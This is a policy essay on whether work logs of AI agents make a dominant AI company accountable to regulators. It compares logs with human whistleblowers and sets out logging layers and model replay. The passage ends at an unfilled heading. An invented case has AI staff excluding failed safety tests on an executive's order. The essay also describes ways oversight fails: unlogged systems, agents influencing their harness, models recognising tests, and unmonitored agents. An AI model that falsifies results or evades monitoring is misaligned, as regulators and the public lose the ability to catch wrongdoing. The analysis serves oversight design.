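# Whether records of AI-performed work make a dominant organization more accountable to outside overseers

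## The argument that recorded work is easier to oversee

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that takes an instruction, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as databases, email and payment systems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of a human operator, which is work a clerk used to do. An organization can be said to have AI staff when AI systems do much of the work that employees did, under instructions from its leaders or from other AI systems. Software then carries out the leaders' orders, perhaps with no human subordinate involved.

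Because AI staff are software, whoever runs them can store a record of the instructions they receive, what they do and what they write. This is called a work record, or log. A transcript is the part of the log that lists one system's inputs, outputs and actions in order. It may include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as the plans an agent considered and rejected, which few managers have ever had on record for human staff.

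The argument concerns records read by overseers, meaning bodies outside management with a right to question it, such as a board of directors, a regulator, a legislature, a court or an appointed auditor. Overseers rarely watch the work as it happens. They depend on what management reports and, occasionally, on what an employee tells them.

Outside overseers are in a weaker position still when the organization is dominant, meaning a company, government or joint project so far ahead in AI that rivals and overseers have few other ways to constrain it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to very powerful AI, raised this worry in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thought that the market for the most advanced AI might narrow to one, two or three companies, and he saw few effective checks in practice on their chief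 executives. He suggested that two separate developers could at least have their AI systems inspect each other's for hidden loyalties, an option a lone developer would not have. Much of a dominant organization's AI would also be used internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that the American and European rules of 2025 concentrate on systems released to outside users, which leaves gaps through which a company's internal systems could escape oversight.

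Human staff are a check on leaders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and warns that automation could leave nobody to refuse or slow down an unlawful order. A footnote extends the point to companies, where the need for many people has limited what one person at the top can do. If AI staff replace people who might have refused, the records of the AI's work would have to give overseers something at least as good as the check that was lost.

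### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or, less formally, a journalist. This definition, which several writers on algorithmic systems have since adopted, is narrower than the loose sense in which politicians and companies use "accountable" as praise. It excludes an actor that is free to give whatever account it pleases, and one that issues explanations to the public when no particular body can question it.

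Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require the possibility of a sanction, though not its actual use, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. He chose the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective in securing redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

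Transparency is different from accountability. Open files may give a forum the information it needs, and Bovens counts them as an important prerequisite, but openness does not by itself involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A company that put ten million transcripts on its website would be highly transparent, but it would still answer to nobody if no body had a duty to read them or a right to ask the chief executive about them. Accountability is also possible with little transparency. A legislative committee can question a minister behind closed doors and force a resignation while the public learns almost nothing.

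Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, apply the distinction to AI agents, arguing that a log can be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, to see which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, and a way for a user or affected person to challenge an agent's actions was clearly visible in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and undisclosed arrangements would not appear in any of them, so the count cannot establish how common such procedures are. It does suggest that people who build and study agents have written far more about recording agents' actions than about holding anyone accountable for them.

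Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a record provides answerability, which becomes accountability only when there is a prospect of correction, redress or sanction. Nian and colleagues use "accountability" in a weaker sense, to mean the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. That sense is too weak for a dominant organization, because an auditor could establish both facts and still be unable to act on them.

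### The case for records at its strongest

Forethought argues that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans" because their thinking appears as text, their work leaves records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for signs of misconduct. It makes this claim in one sentence of an article on a broader topic, and the argument deserves a fuller statement.

An investigator who wants to know why an employee did something has to rely on emails and on testimony from someone with a reason to slant it. AI staff that reason in text leave an account written at the time of the act, before anyone knew there would be an inquiry. This account also takes no extra effort to produce. A logging system can store an agent's every tool call, whether or not anyone thinks the moment important, whereas minutes of a human meeting exist only if someone writes them, and that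 person may be a party to the misconduct. A stored transcript also doesn't fade over the years a lawsuit takes, as a witness's memory does.

Investigators can also replay the work of AI staff, provided that the organization has kept the model. They can run the same model on the recorded inputs, remove one instruction and see whether its conduct changes, and they can repeat the test many times. Questioning people offers no close equivalent, because a human witness who is asked what he would have done under other orders can only guess.

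Recorded work may help most with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In a big organization, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what, and conduct becomes, in his phrase, an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Overseers then tend to blame the whole organization or its head, and the people who acted may escape blame. AI staff can pass work to one another in written messages. If the organization keeps every message, an overseer can trace an act from the system that performed it, through the systems that delegated it, to the human who ordered it.

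Records might deter misconduct even if no one reads them. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad judgement often adjust their conduct beforehand. An executive who knows that every order is recorded may therefore decide not to give an improper one. A whistleblower, by contrast, has to be present, notice the wrong and accept the risk of reporting it.

### Five conditions

Much hangs on the words "in principle", and an invented case shows how much. An AI company has to send a regulator its safety-test results for a new model. The rules allow a failure rate of 5%, and the tests have come out at 8%. The chief executive tells AI staff to alter the results before the regulator sees them, and they do. Before automation the order would have had to pass through engineers and managers, any of whom might have objected. Now it passes through software, and the best evidence of it is a transcript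 that contains the order, the model's reasoning about it and the edit to the file. That transcript makes the company more accountable only if five conditions hold:

1. The record is truthful: it shows the order, the reasoning and the edit as they happened.
2. Someone keeps it until an overseer asks for it.
3. Overseers can obtain it.
4. They can find what matters in it.
5. They can act on what they find.

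Truthful records must avoid misleading omissions as well as lies. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, who surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for *Accountability Capture* (2025), warn that employees may change how they work to evade it. For example, a chief executive who knows that the company stores prompts can telephone a loyal deputy, who then types a bland request to recalculate the results by a revised method. The transcript is accurate but omits the chief executive's order. Gaps in a log's design can do as much harm as deliberate evasion. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field on which a rule depends, no number of other entries can settle whether anyone broke the rule. If a company requires the head of testing to approve any change to results, but its log has no place for approvals, the regulator cannot tell from the log whether the head of testing approved a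 change.

Overseers also cannot assume that anyone keeps the record. The LessWrong post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* asks AI companies, at a minimum, to log all their internal use of frontier models and analyze the logs afterwards. Getting access to the record is also difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct an agent's actions. This requirement is sensible, but it does not specify who authorizes those parties. In the invented case, the chief executive's own company would do so unless a law provided otherwise.

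A regulator that receives every record may still miss the important ones. A large organization with AI staff might produce more text in a day than an agency could read in a year, and an altered figure would appear in one edit among millions. Chappidi and colleagues hold that useful records are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives them. A complete set of transcripts may well be accurate, but it is hardly proportionate and, without good tools, not comprehensible.

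Finally, a regulator who has found the edit must be able to do something the company wants to avoid, such as block the model's release or take the chief executive to court. This is the consequence in Bovens's definition. Dominance weakens accountability most at this step, because a government that relies on the company's systems may hesitate to use its legal powers.

Nian and colleagues also set out five requirements for a sound audit, all of which they consider necessary. An auditor must be able to recover the actions, see their context, check them against policy, trace responsibility and trust the evidence. These requirements all concern the quality of the evidence, so a record could meet them even if the company never showed it to outsiders.

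The five conditions for accountability can be much less likely to hold together than each is to hold alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition holds in 90% of cases of misconduct, independently of the others. All five would then hold in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). For all five to hold in 90% of cases, each would have to hold in about 98%.

Independence is the wrong assumption, though, when the wrongdoer runs the organization. A middle manager who fakes a figure has no say over how long the company keeps its logs or how its lawyers answer the regulator. A chief executive may control how an order is sent, when records are deleted, how the company answers a demand for documents and what form those documents take, and may also have some influence over the government.

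Suppose there are 100 cases of misconduct, 90 by people lower down and 10 by the leadership. Each condition holds 97% of the time in the ordinary cases and 30% of the time in the leadership cases, and the conditions are independent within each group. Each condition still holds in about 90% of all cases, as before. But all five conditions now hold together in about 77 of the 90 ordinary cases (0.97^5 is about 86%) and in almost none of the 10 leadership cases (0.3^5 is about 0.2%). The overall success rate has risen from 59% to 77%. An inspector who looked only at that rate would conclude that records were working fairly well, even though the chief executive who altered the safety results would almost never be caught.

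Fixing some of the conditions helps, but the chain cannot hold more often than its least reliable condition does. If outsiders took charge of keeping, access, search and enforcement in the leadership cases, each of those conditions might hold 97% of the time. But if the chief executive could still keep the order out of the log seven times in ten, the chain would hold in only about 27% of those cases.

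## What human whistleblowers tell overseers, and what they miss

When a leader is the wrongdoer, overseers now often rely on a whistleblower, an insider who reports the organization's misconduct to someone who might act on it. The evidence suggests that whistleblowers have told outsiders less than their heroic reputation implies.

### Who exposes fraud, and how much stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud. They began with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find who had first exposed it, which was not always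 the person the press later called the whistleblower. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually named.

Someone other than the company's own governance exposed the fraud in 152 of the cases. Employees did so in 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, the press and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for about 10%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 7%. Dyck and his co-authors think employees do well because they learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while most outsiders have to go looking for it.

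The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all fraud comes to light. It also misses frauds that a board stopped quietly. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. An employee who secretly tipped off a reporter would be counted as the press, so the 17% figure may understate what employees contributed.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate frauds that come to light, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its former clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, journalists and short sellers all had reason to search the clients' books for another Enron. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun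 earlier were exposed at these companies and at others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30 frauds per thousand companies were exposed among former Andersen clients and 10 per thousand elsewhere. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it, since even the intense search could have missed some.

The study's best estimate is that about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Different measures of misconduct gave estimates from 29% to 52%. These figures depend on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier accounting research supports that assumption, but if it is wrong, normal scrutiny detects a larger share of frauds than the estimate implies.

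Multiplying the two results gives a rough baseline for judging records. Employees were the first to expose 27 of the 216 known frauds, or one in eight. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees first exposed about 4% of all frauds. This calculation combines estimates from different samples and leaves out employees who got a fraud stopped internally, so only its order of magnitude can be trusted.

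Tips look far more productive in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly 24% of the cases.

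These are frauds against the employer, such as theft and false billing, and management usually wants to hear about them. The survey cannot show how often employees report a fraud that the organization itself commits against customers, investors or the public, where the manager who receives the tip may be the culprit. It also covers only the largest case each examiner had recently investigated, and only if the investigation was complete and had identified a likely perpetrator. The board of directors heard about the fraud in only 25% of cases, and organizations referred 54% to law enforcement, the lowest share in the last ten editions. Of the organizations that made no referral, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

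### What a whistleblower does for an overseer

In the earlier example, an invented AI company's safety tests came out at 8% when the rules allow 5%. Suppose an engineer on the testing team goes to the regulator. She noticed the change because she remembers the original result. Out of thousands of files, she brings two versions of one table, and she can explain that nobody on the team had used the second version's "revised method" before that week. Without her there would be no inquiry, because the regulator had no reason to ask about the table. The company also can't delete her copy or refuse to hand it over.

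A stored transcript contains evidence of the edit, but someone still has to notice that evidence and select it. Software can do some of this, as it already does in ordinary fraud control. In ACFE's detailed table of losses, tips account for 341 cases and automated monitoring of transactions or data for 50. Frauds found by monitoring had run for a median of seven months, compared with twelve for those found through tips. Software may catch the simpler frauds, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that it would have caught the others sooner.

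Interpreting records often takes knowledge that no file contains. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes the case of Frederic Whitehurst, who told his superiors at the FBI that many of its forensic tests were pseudoscience. An outsider who read the laboratory's files might have seen only analysts following their usual procedure, while Whitehurst could tell that the procedure itself was unsound.

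Human whistleblowers can come forward without being asked. Records of AI work give overseers no such warning unless someone designs the AI staff to report misconduct themselves, so an overseer who has to request a transcript must first suspect that it contains evidence of misconduct. When a whistleblower takes documents out of the organization, as Edward Snowden did at the US National Security Agency (NSA), the overseer also doesn't have to depend on the organization to keep or release the evidence.

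A whistleblower cannot impose consequences. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. The scandal became public in 1998.

### Why employees stay silent or speak late

Retaliation is the obvious reason employees keep quiet. In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, the employee alleged that the company had responded by firing them, pressuring them to resign or significantly changing their duties. Many moved to another industry, and often to another town. A large minority hid their identity (the manuscript gives both 37% and 45%). These figures cover only employees who spoke up, and those who didn't may have expected worse treatment.

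Employees are more likely to expose fraud when they can earn a reward for it. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Three settled cases in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The chance of such a reward is best in health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. There was no sign that the prospect of a reward had produced more frivolous suits. By contrast, the economists found no evidence that the protection the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave whistleblowers after Enron had any effect. If that holds more widely, a law that only forbids retaliation may do little to encourage whistleblowing.

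Besides rewards, sources of mixed motives include fear of prosecution, which seems to have mattered in about 35% of the cases with a named employee, and anger over a dismissal, since 29% involved a wrongful-dismissal suit. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by betting against its shares, stopped when he realized he was breaking insider-trading rules, and then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. A company's lawyers can use such a history to attack a whistleblower, although it has no bearing on whether a document is genuine. Records have a real advantage here because a transcript has no personal motives.

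Records of AI work may also help overseers where each employee knows only part of an operation. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives this kind of division as one reason to doubt that secrets usually get out. He cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided operations into compartments so that any one leak would reveal little. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might see an altered table without ever learning who ordered the change. Stored messages between AI staff could show who ordered it.

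Whistleblowers also tend to arrive late. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years after it had become an effective treatment, until Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. In ACFE's cases, frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. Part of the delay comes from loyalty, or at least from following procedure. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organizations.

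### Policies at AI companies

Most of these problems have already appeared at AI companies. In July 2024 insiders warned that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written around December 2025, finds that the policy offers few specific protections. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Most OpenAI employees can be dismissed at will and could lose large future payouts, so they have a strong incentive to stay quiet even if no one threatens them.

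AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. None had published figures on how many reports it received or what came of them. Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second. A published policy lets outsiders judge the rules, but it is weak evidence of how a company applies them. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know or understand their company's system, and that some suspect a report would be useless or a trap.

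Companies can also restrain former employees through contract terms other than confidentiality clauses. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical book about the company, it enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. Her book was already in print, but someone who has not yet spoken has more reason to be deterred by her case.

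California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, extends whistleblower protection to staff of frontier AI companies. However, it defines "employees" more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and sets a higher bar for the information it covers. The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive provides general protections, and by late 2025 the EU had opened a secure channel for reports about AI. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but according to Transformer it was unlikely to pass soon.

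Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that conventional protections may not fit the worst risks. A law that protects people who report illegal conduct does little for an engineer whose company is doing something dangerous but still legal. Automation also limits what all these laws can do, because they protect people, and an organization that hands its work to AI has fewer people to protect.

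### When fewer people know

The chance that someone will report misconduct depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking out, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* people speaks out is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 87% for 100 people and about 10% for five. If automation cuts the number who know from 100 to five, each of the five would need about a 33% chance of speaking out to bring the overall chance back to 87%.

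The 2% figure is invented. Grimes tried to estimate the real one in a paper meant to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret. His model also treats leaks as independent. If *N* people keep a secret and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, the expected rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N per year, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ). He worked backwards from the Tuskegee study, the FBI laboratory and the NSA's surveillance program PRISM, assuming that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. To favor the conspirators, he overstated how many people had known, counting all 30,000 NSA staff for PRISM. This gave a lower bound on *p* of about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year.

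By Grimes's estimates, secrets kept by small groups are quite safe. At the highest of his three rates, a group of 100 has about a 21% chance of exposure over ten years, and a group of five has about a 1% chance. At the lowest rate, even a group of 100 has only about a 0.4% chance. These are cautious lower bounds, but 2% per person seems high by comparison.

In the model as first published, the cumulative chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes corrected the equations in *Correction* (2016) and maintained that his conclusions, which assumed a group of constant size, still held. Robbins (2017) criticized the mathematics in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and a critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the model's input values "completely unsupportable".

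The inputs are the more serious weakness. All three cases are secrets that came out, and Hagen notes that nobody can count the ones that never did. Leak rates estimated only from failed conspiracies could be too high for conspiracies in general, however cautiously Grimes chose the headcounts. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A company that hides a bad test result until its model is on the market may not much mind a leak two years later. A single leak also does not always expose a conspiracy, although Grimes assumed it would. People had raised ethical questions about Tuskegee before Buxtun, and organizations can often deny an insider's allegations until most people lose interest.

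People in one organization also don't decide independently whether to speak, because they share a boss, a legal department and a memory of what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose fear holds each person's chance of speaking to 0.5% in nine organizations out of ten, while in the tenth it is 15.5%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 people speaks is about 45%, rather than the 87% the simple formula gives. For five people, it is 8% rather than 10%. A large staff therefore protects overseers less than the formula suggests, and automation that cut the staff from 100 to five would remove less protection than it suggests, though still most of it. A leader who can choose which five people remain will also choose loyal ones, and if each has a 0.5% chance of speaking, the chance that any of them does is about 2.5%.

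### How records can expose the whistleblower

The people who remain in an automated organization would work through systems that log what they do. When the engineer asks an AI assistant to find the original test results, the system logs her request and records when she opens or copies the file. If the table later appears in a newspaper, management can list everyone who viewed it, compare the leaked version with each person's copy, and have an AI system search their messages for similar wording or signs of discontent. A search that once took investigators weeks could take an afternoon, and with only five suspects, even a crude one might be enough to identify the source.

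Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leakers, who may be selling trade secrets or giving away the details of a dangerous model. But the same logs can be used to find whistleblowers, and management decides whom to look for. Even fairly innocent records can frighten people. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken training on the company's whistleblowing process. Another respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. If better logs cut each person's chance of speaking up from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent people speaks up drops from 87% to 39%, even if automation replaces none of them.

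So the same logging that is supposed to make up for the loss of human witnesses may deter the remaining ones from speaking up. The risk depends largely on who can read the logs. If management alone holds them, the engineer has to copy the table to prove her claim, and copying it may identify her. But if an outside body already holds a copy that management cannot search or alter, she can tell the regulator which day's transcripts to read and need not take anything herself.

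## What a record of AI work contains, and whether it is true

Even if an outside body holds the transcripts and the engineer has told the regulator which day to read, what the regulator learns depends on what the logging system recorded that day and whether the entries are true.

Researchers began listing what to record about AI agents while the agents still struggled with simple tasks. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that regulators would need to know "where, why, how, and by whom" agents were used. They examined three ways to find out: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They also considered agents that a company uses only internally, and thought these might matter most in banks and cloud providers, on which much else depends. They did not recommend adopting the measures immediately,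 because the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), finds that regulators and standards bodies increasingly agree that logs should be automatic, reveal tampering, and be complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions.

### The layers of a record

The simplest entries record who ran which model and when, so an investigator can trace an act to a session started under a particular account. Bengio and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that show who authorized them and for what, and they cite an OpenID Foundation proposal that agents stop acting as if they were the user. If AI staff work under the chief executive's own login, an investigator cannot tell from the log what the executive typed and what an agent did in the executive's name. These entries take up almost no storage. Most of the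 effort goes into managing credentials for agents that other programs may create, copy and delete within minutes.

The model named in a log may also not be the one that did the work, since someone could have altered it or substituted another. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) has built a prototype to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. While building it, the company began attaching cryptographic signatures to all the text that passes through its models internally. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), is to stop a sophisticated attacker from secretly modifying a model after training. An auditor who distrusts the company could use the same kind of check, provided the company does not control the result.

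The next layer is the instructions, which include the standing instructions that apply to every task and the request for the particular task. They are the best evidence of what someone ordered the AI to do. They are short and take little space to store, but they can be sensitive because people type trade secrets, legal questions and personal matters into AI systems.

Records of actions show which tools an agent used, what it asked each tool to do and what came back. An investigator can use them to establish that an agent opened a file, changed a number or sent an email. The agent's final output shows what it reported to the person who gave the task, and therefore what that person had a chance to know. Tool results can be bulky, since an agent may read a whole database. A company can save space by storing a digest instead of the full result. A digest is a short code computed from a file, which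 can be used to check whether another copy matches the original but not to restore the original if it is lost. Logs of tool use also attract attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure these logs separately because they may contain sensitive inputs.

Messages between AI systems show how an order traveled. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when one agent had created another. A more recent design, *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), by two employees of the software company JFrog, specifies a log for each session, meaning one run of one agent. The log must contain a session identifier, a list of timed events, and the name and version of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The name of the model and the identifier of the parent session, which started this one, are optional, so a log could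 meet the specification without showing which system had passed on the order. A separate signed statement must name an accountable owner, but it doesn't show that this person gave the order.

The chain of thought can show what an AI system wrote about its task before acting, including any suspicion that the order was improper. Developers have a commercial reason to guard this text because competitors can train their own models on it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tested its defenses against such copying by training base models on transcripts from its live systems. A company that rents its AI from a developer may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or none, and can give an investigator no more than it received.

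The last layer is the saved model, which lets investigators run the work again. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting that drive costs far more than buying it, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model without the developer's permission.

Storage space is rarely what stops a company from keeping text records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes Anthropic's search of its own stored records. Assuming each transcript takes up 100 kilobytes, or roughly 15,000 words, all 481 million would fill about 48 terabytes, which a few large hard drives could hold. Even ten times as much would be cheap to store for a company that can afford to train such models. Privacy, trade secrets and security are more serious reasons not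 to keep everything.

### A record of the altered safety results

Suppose that the 8% failure rate in the invented case came from 80 failures in 1,000 tests, and that the chief executive typed the order to get it under the 5% limit. A fairly complete record might look like this:

| Time | Entry in the record | What it proves about the executive's order |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Session 41 begins under the chief executive's account | Someone with access to the account began the session |
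| 9:03 | An instruction to get the failure rate in the regulator's table below 5% by noon | The account's user wanted a particular result, whatever the tests had found |
| 9:04 | Session 41 starts session 42 and asks it to recalculate the table by a revised method | The order led to the request that produced the edit |
| 9:05 | Session 42's chain of thought notes that leaving out 40 failed tests would bring the rate to 4.2% | The AI system knew how the change would lower the rate, but nothing here shows that the executive knew |
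| 9:07 | A tool call replaces 8% with 4.2%, and the file system confirms the change | Someone or something carried out the order |
| 9:08 | Session 41 reports to the account that the rate is now 4.2% because it has excluded 40 failed tests | The account's user had a chance to learn how the rate had fallen |

The 9:03 entry is the most damaging, but it doesn't prove that the chief executive was at the keyboard. An investigator would want building-access records, phone location data or the testimony of an assistant who sometimes uses the account. The 9:08 entry makes it harder for the executive to claim that the AI acted alone, because the executive could have corrected the table before noon.

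Now suppose the regulator receives only the log of session 42, with no link to its parent. Every entry is accurate. The log shows a request to recalculate a table, some reasoning about which tests to leave out, and an edit. A company lawyer could plausibly call this a methodological error by the AI, because all the evidence of the order is in session 41.

### Running the work again

Investigators can test the lawyer's explanation by replay, running the saved model on the recorded inputs with and without the demand for a rate below 5%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one run in each condition is not enough. If the model leaves out failed tests in 19 of 20 runs with the demand and in none of 20 runs without it, the demand very probably caused the edit. If it leaves them out in 19 of 20 runs either way, the model or its standing instructions are at fault, and the executive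 has a better defense.

An employee questioned about the altered table would know that an inquiry was under way, but a saved model starts each replay with no memory of its earlier runs unless someone supplies one.

Because a model's output varies randomly, investigators may need many runs to reproduce unusual conduct. If a model does something in only 3% of runs, they need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.97⁹⁹ is about 0.95). A replay that doesn't reproduce the recorded act therefore doesn't prove that the record is false. Switching off the random choice of words makes replays more consistent, but small differences in how chips round numbers can still change the text.

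Tools cause a different problem because the agent may have read a live database that has since changed. Investigators therefore have to feed it the recorded results of its tool calls, which works as long as the agent takes the same steps. But when rerun without the executive's demand, the agent might open a file it did not open originally, and the record would contain no result for that call. Investigators would have to guess what the file contained or build a substitute, and an artificial-looking substitute might lead the model to recognize that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues treat models' ability to recognize tests as a growing obstacle to safety evaluations.

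Replay is impossible if the company has deleted the model's weights. If the weights still exist, investigators need permission to use them and enough computing power to run them. A company that insists on running the replay itself could use a different version of the model, and a trustworthy check on the weights would help detect this. Even a perfect replay shows only how the model responds to an instruction, not who gave it.

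### What falls outside the record

A record of AI work starts when an AI system receives an input, so it doesn't include an order that the chief executive gives a deputy by telephone. It also wouldn't include decisions the executive might have made weeks earlier that explain the order, such as promising investors an early launch or agreeing with two directors to ignore an unfavorable test. Investigators would still need diaries, board papers and witnesses.

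Some decisions take effect through training. If a company trained its AI staff to interpret ambiguous test results in its favor, nobody would have to order them to do so later. The transcripts would show agents following a consistent method, and replay would confirm that they always behave that way. To find the cause, an investigator would need records of how the company trained the model.

Other work happens on unlogged systems, such as a personal account with another AI provider or a laptop running a model anyone can download. A leader can use these gaps deliberately, but many arise because nobody connected a system to the log. Kainan and Hershman point out that the usual controls sit inside the harness, which the agent may be able to influence. They propose keeping session logs out of the agent's reach, for example with a proxy, a program between the agent and its model and tools that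 records whatever passes through it. They do not report how well this design works in practice.

### How much AI companies log of their own use

Little was known in 2025 about how AI companies used their own systems, let alone how much of that use they logged. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a significant information gap throughout their study of the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The LessWrong post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company specifically says it can. The post was based only on public materials, and companies that said nothing may still have been keeping logs.

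Anthropic has since disclosed a fair amount about its monitoring. The contents page of its *2025 pilot risk report* lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The monitoring of Claude Code was offline, meaning that it took place after the work was done, so Anthropic must have kept some record of at least the work it monitored. In a later risk report, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. In August 2026, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal work by agents running on its frontier models.

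The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to an exception in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a case in which unrestricted agents that nobody monitored had access to sensitive resources. Even a small gap in a company's logs could hide an order if the gap covered the chief executive's account.

Logs can also fail as a side effect of another decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the company's safety filters from blocking dangerous requests and from recording the requests they would have flagged. About 50,000 people working through human-feedback platforms had access with this setting on from May 2025 to April 2026. Raw transcripts survived, so investigators could still search them for dangerous requests, but without a list of the ones the filters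 would have flagged.

Anthropic wants "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and plans to have AI search them for misconduct by people and AI systems. In October 2026 this was still a goal. Given the known gaps in Anthropic's records, an overseer in 2026 could not assume that a leading AI company had a complete record of its own AI's work. Anthropic does not necessarily log less than its competitors, because, as thezvi remarks, it had no obligation to disclose much of what its risk report contains.

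### Whether the reasoning is true

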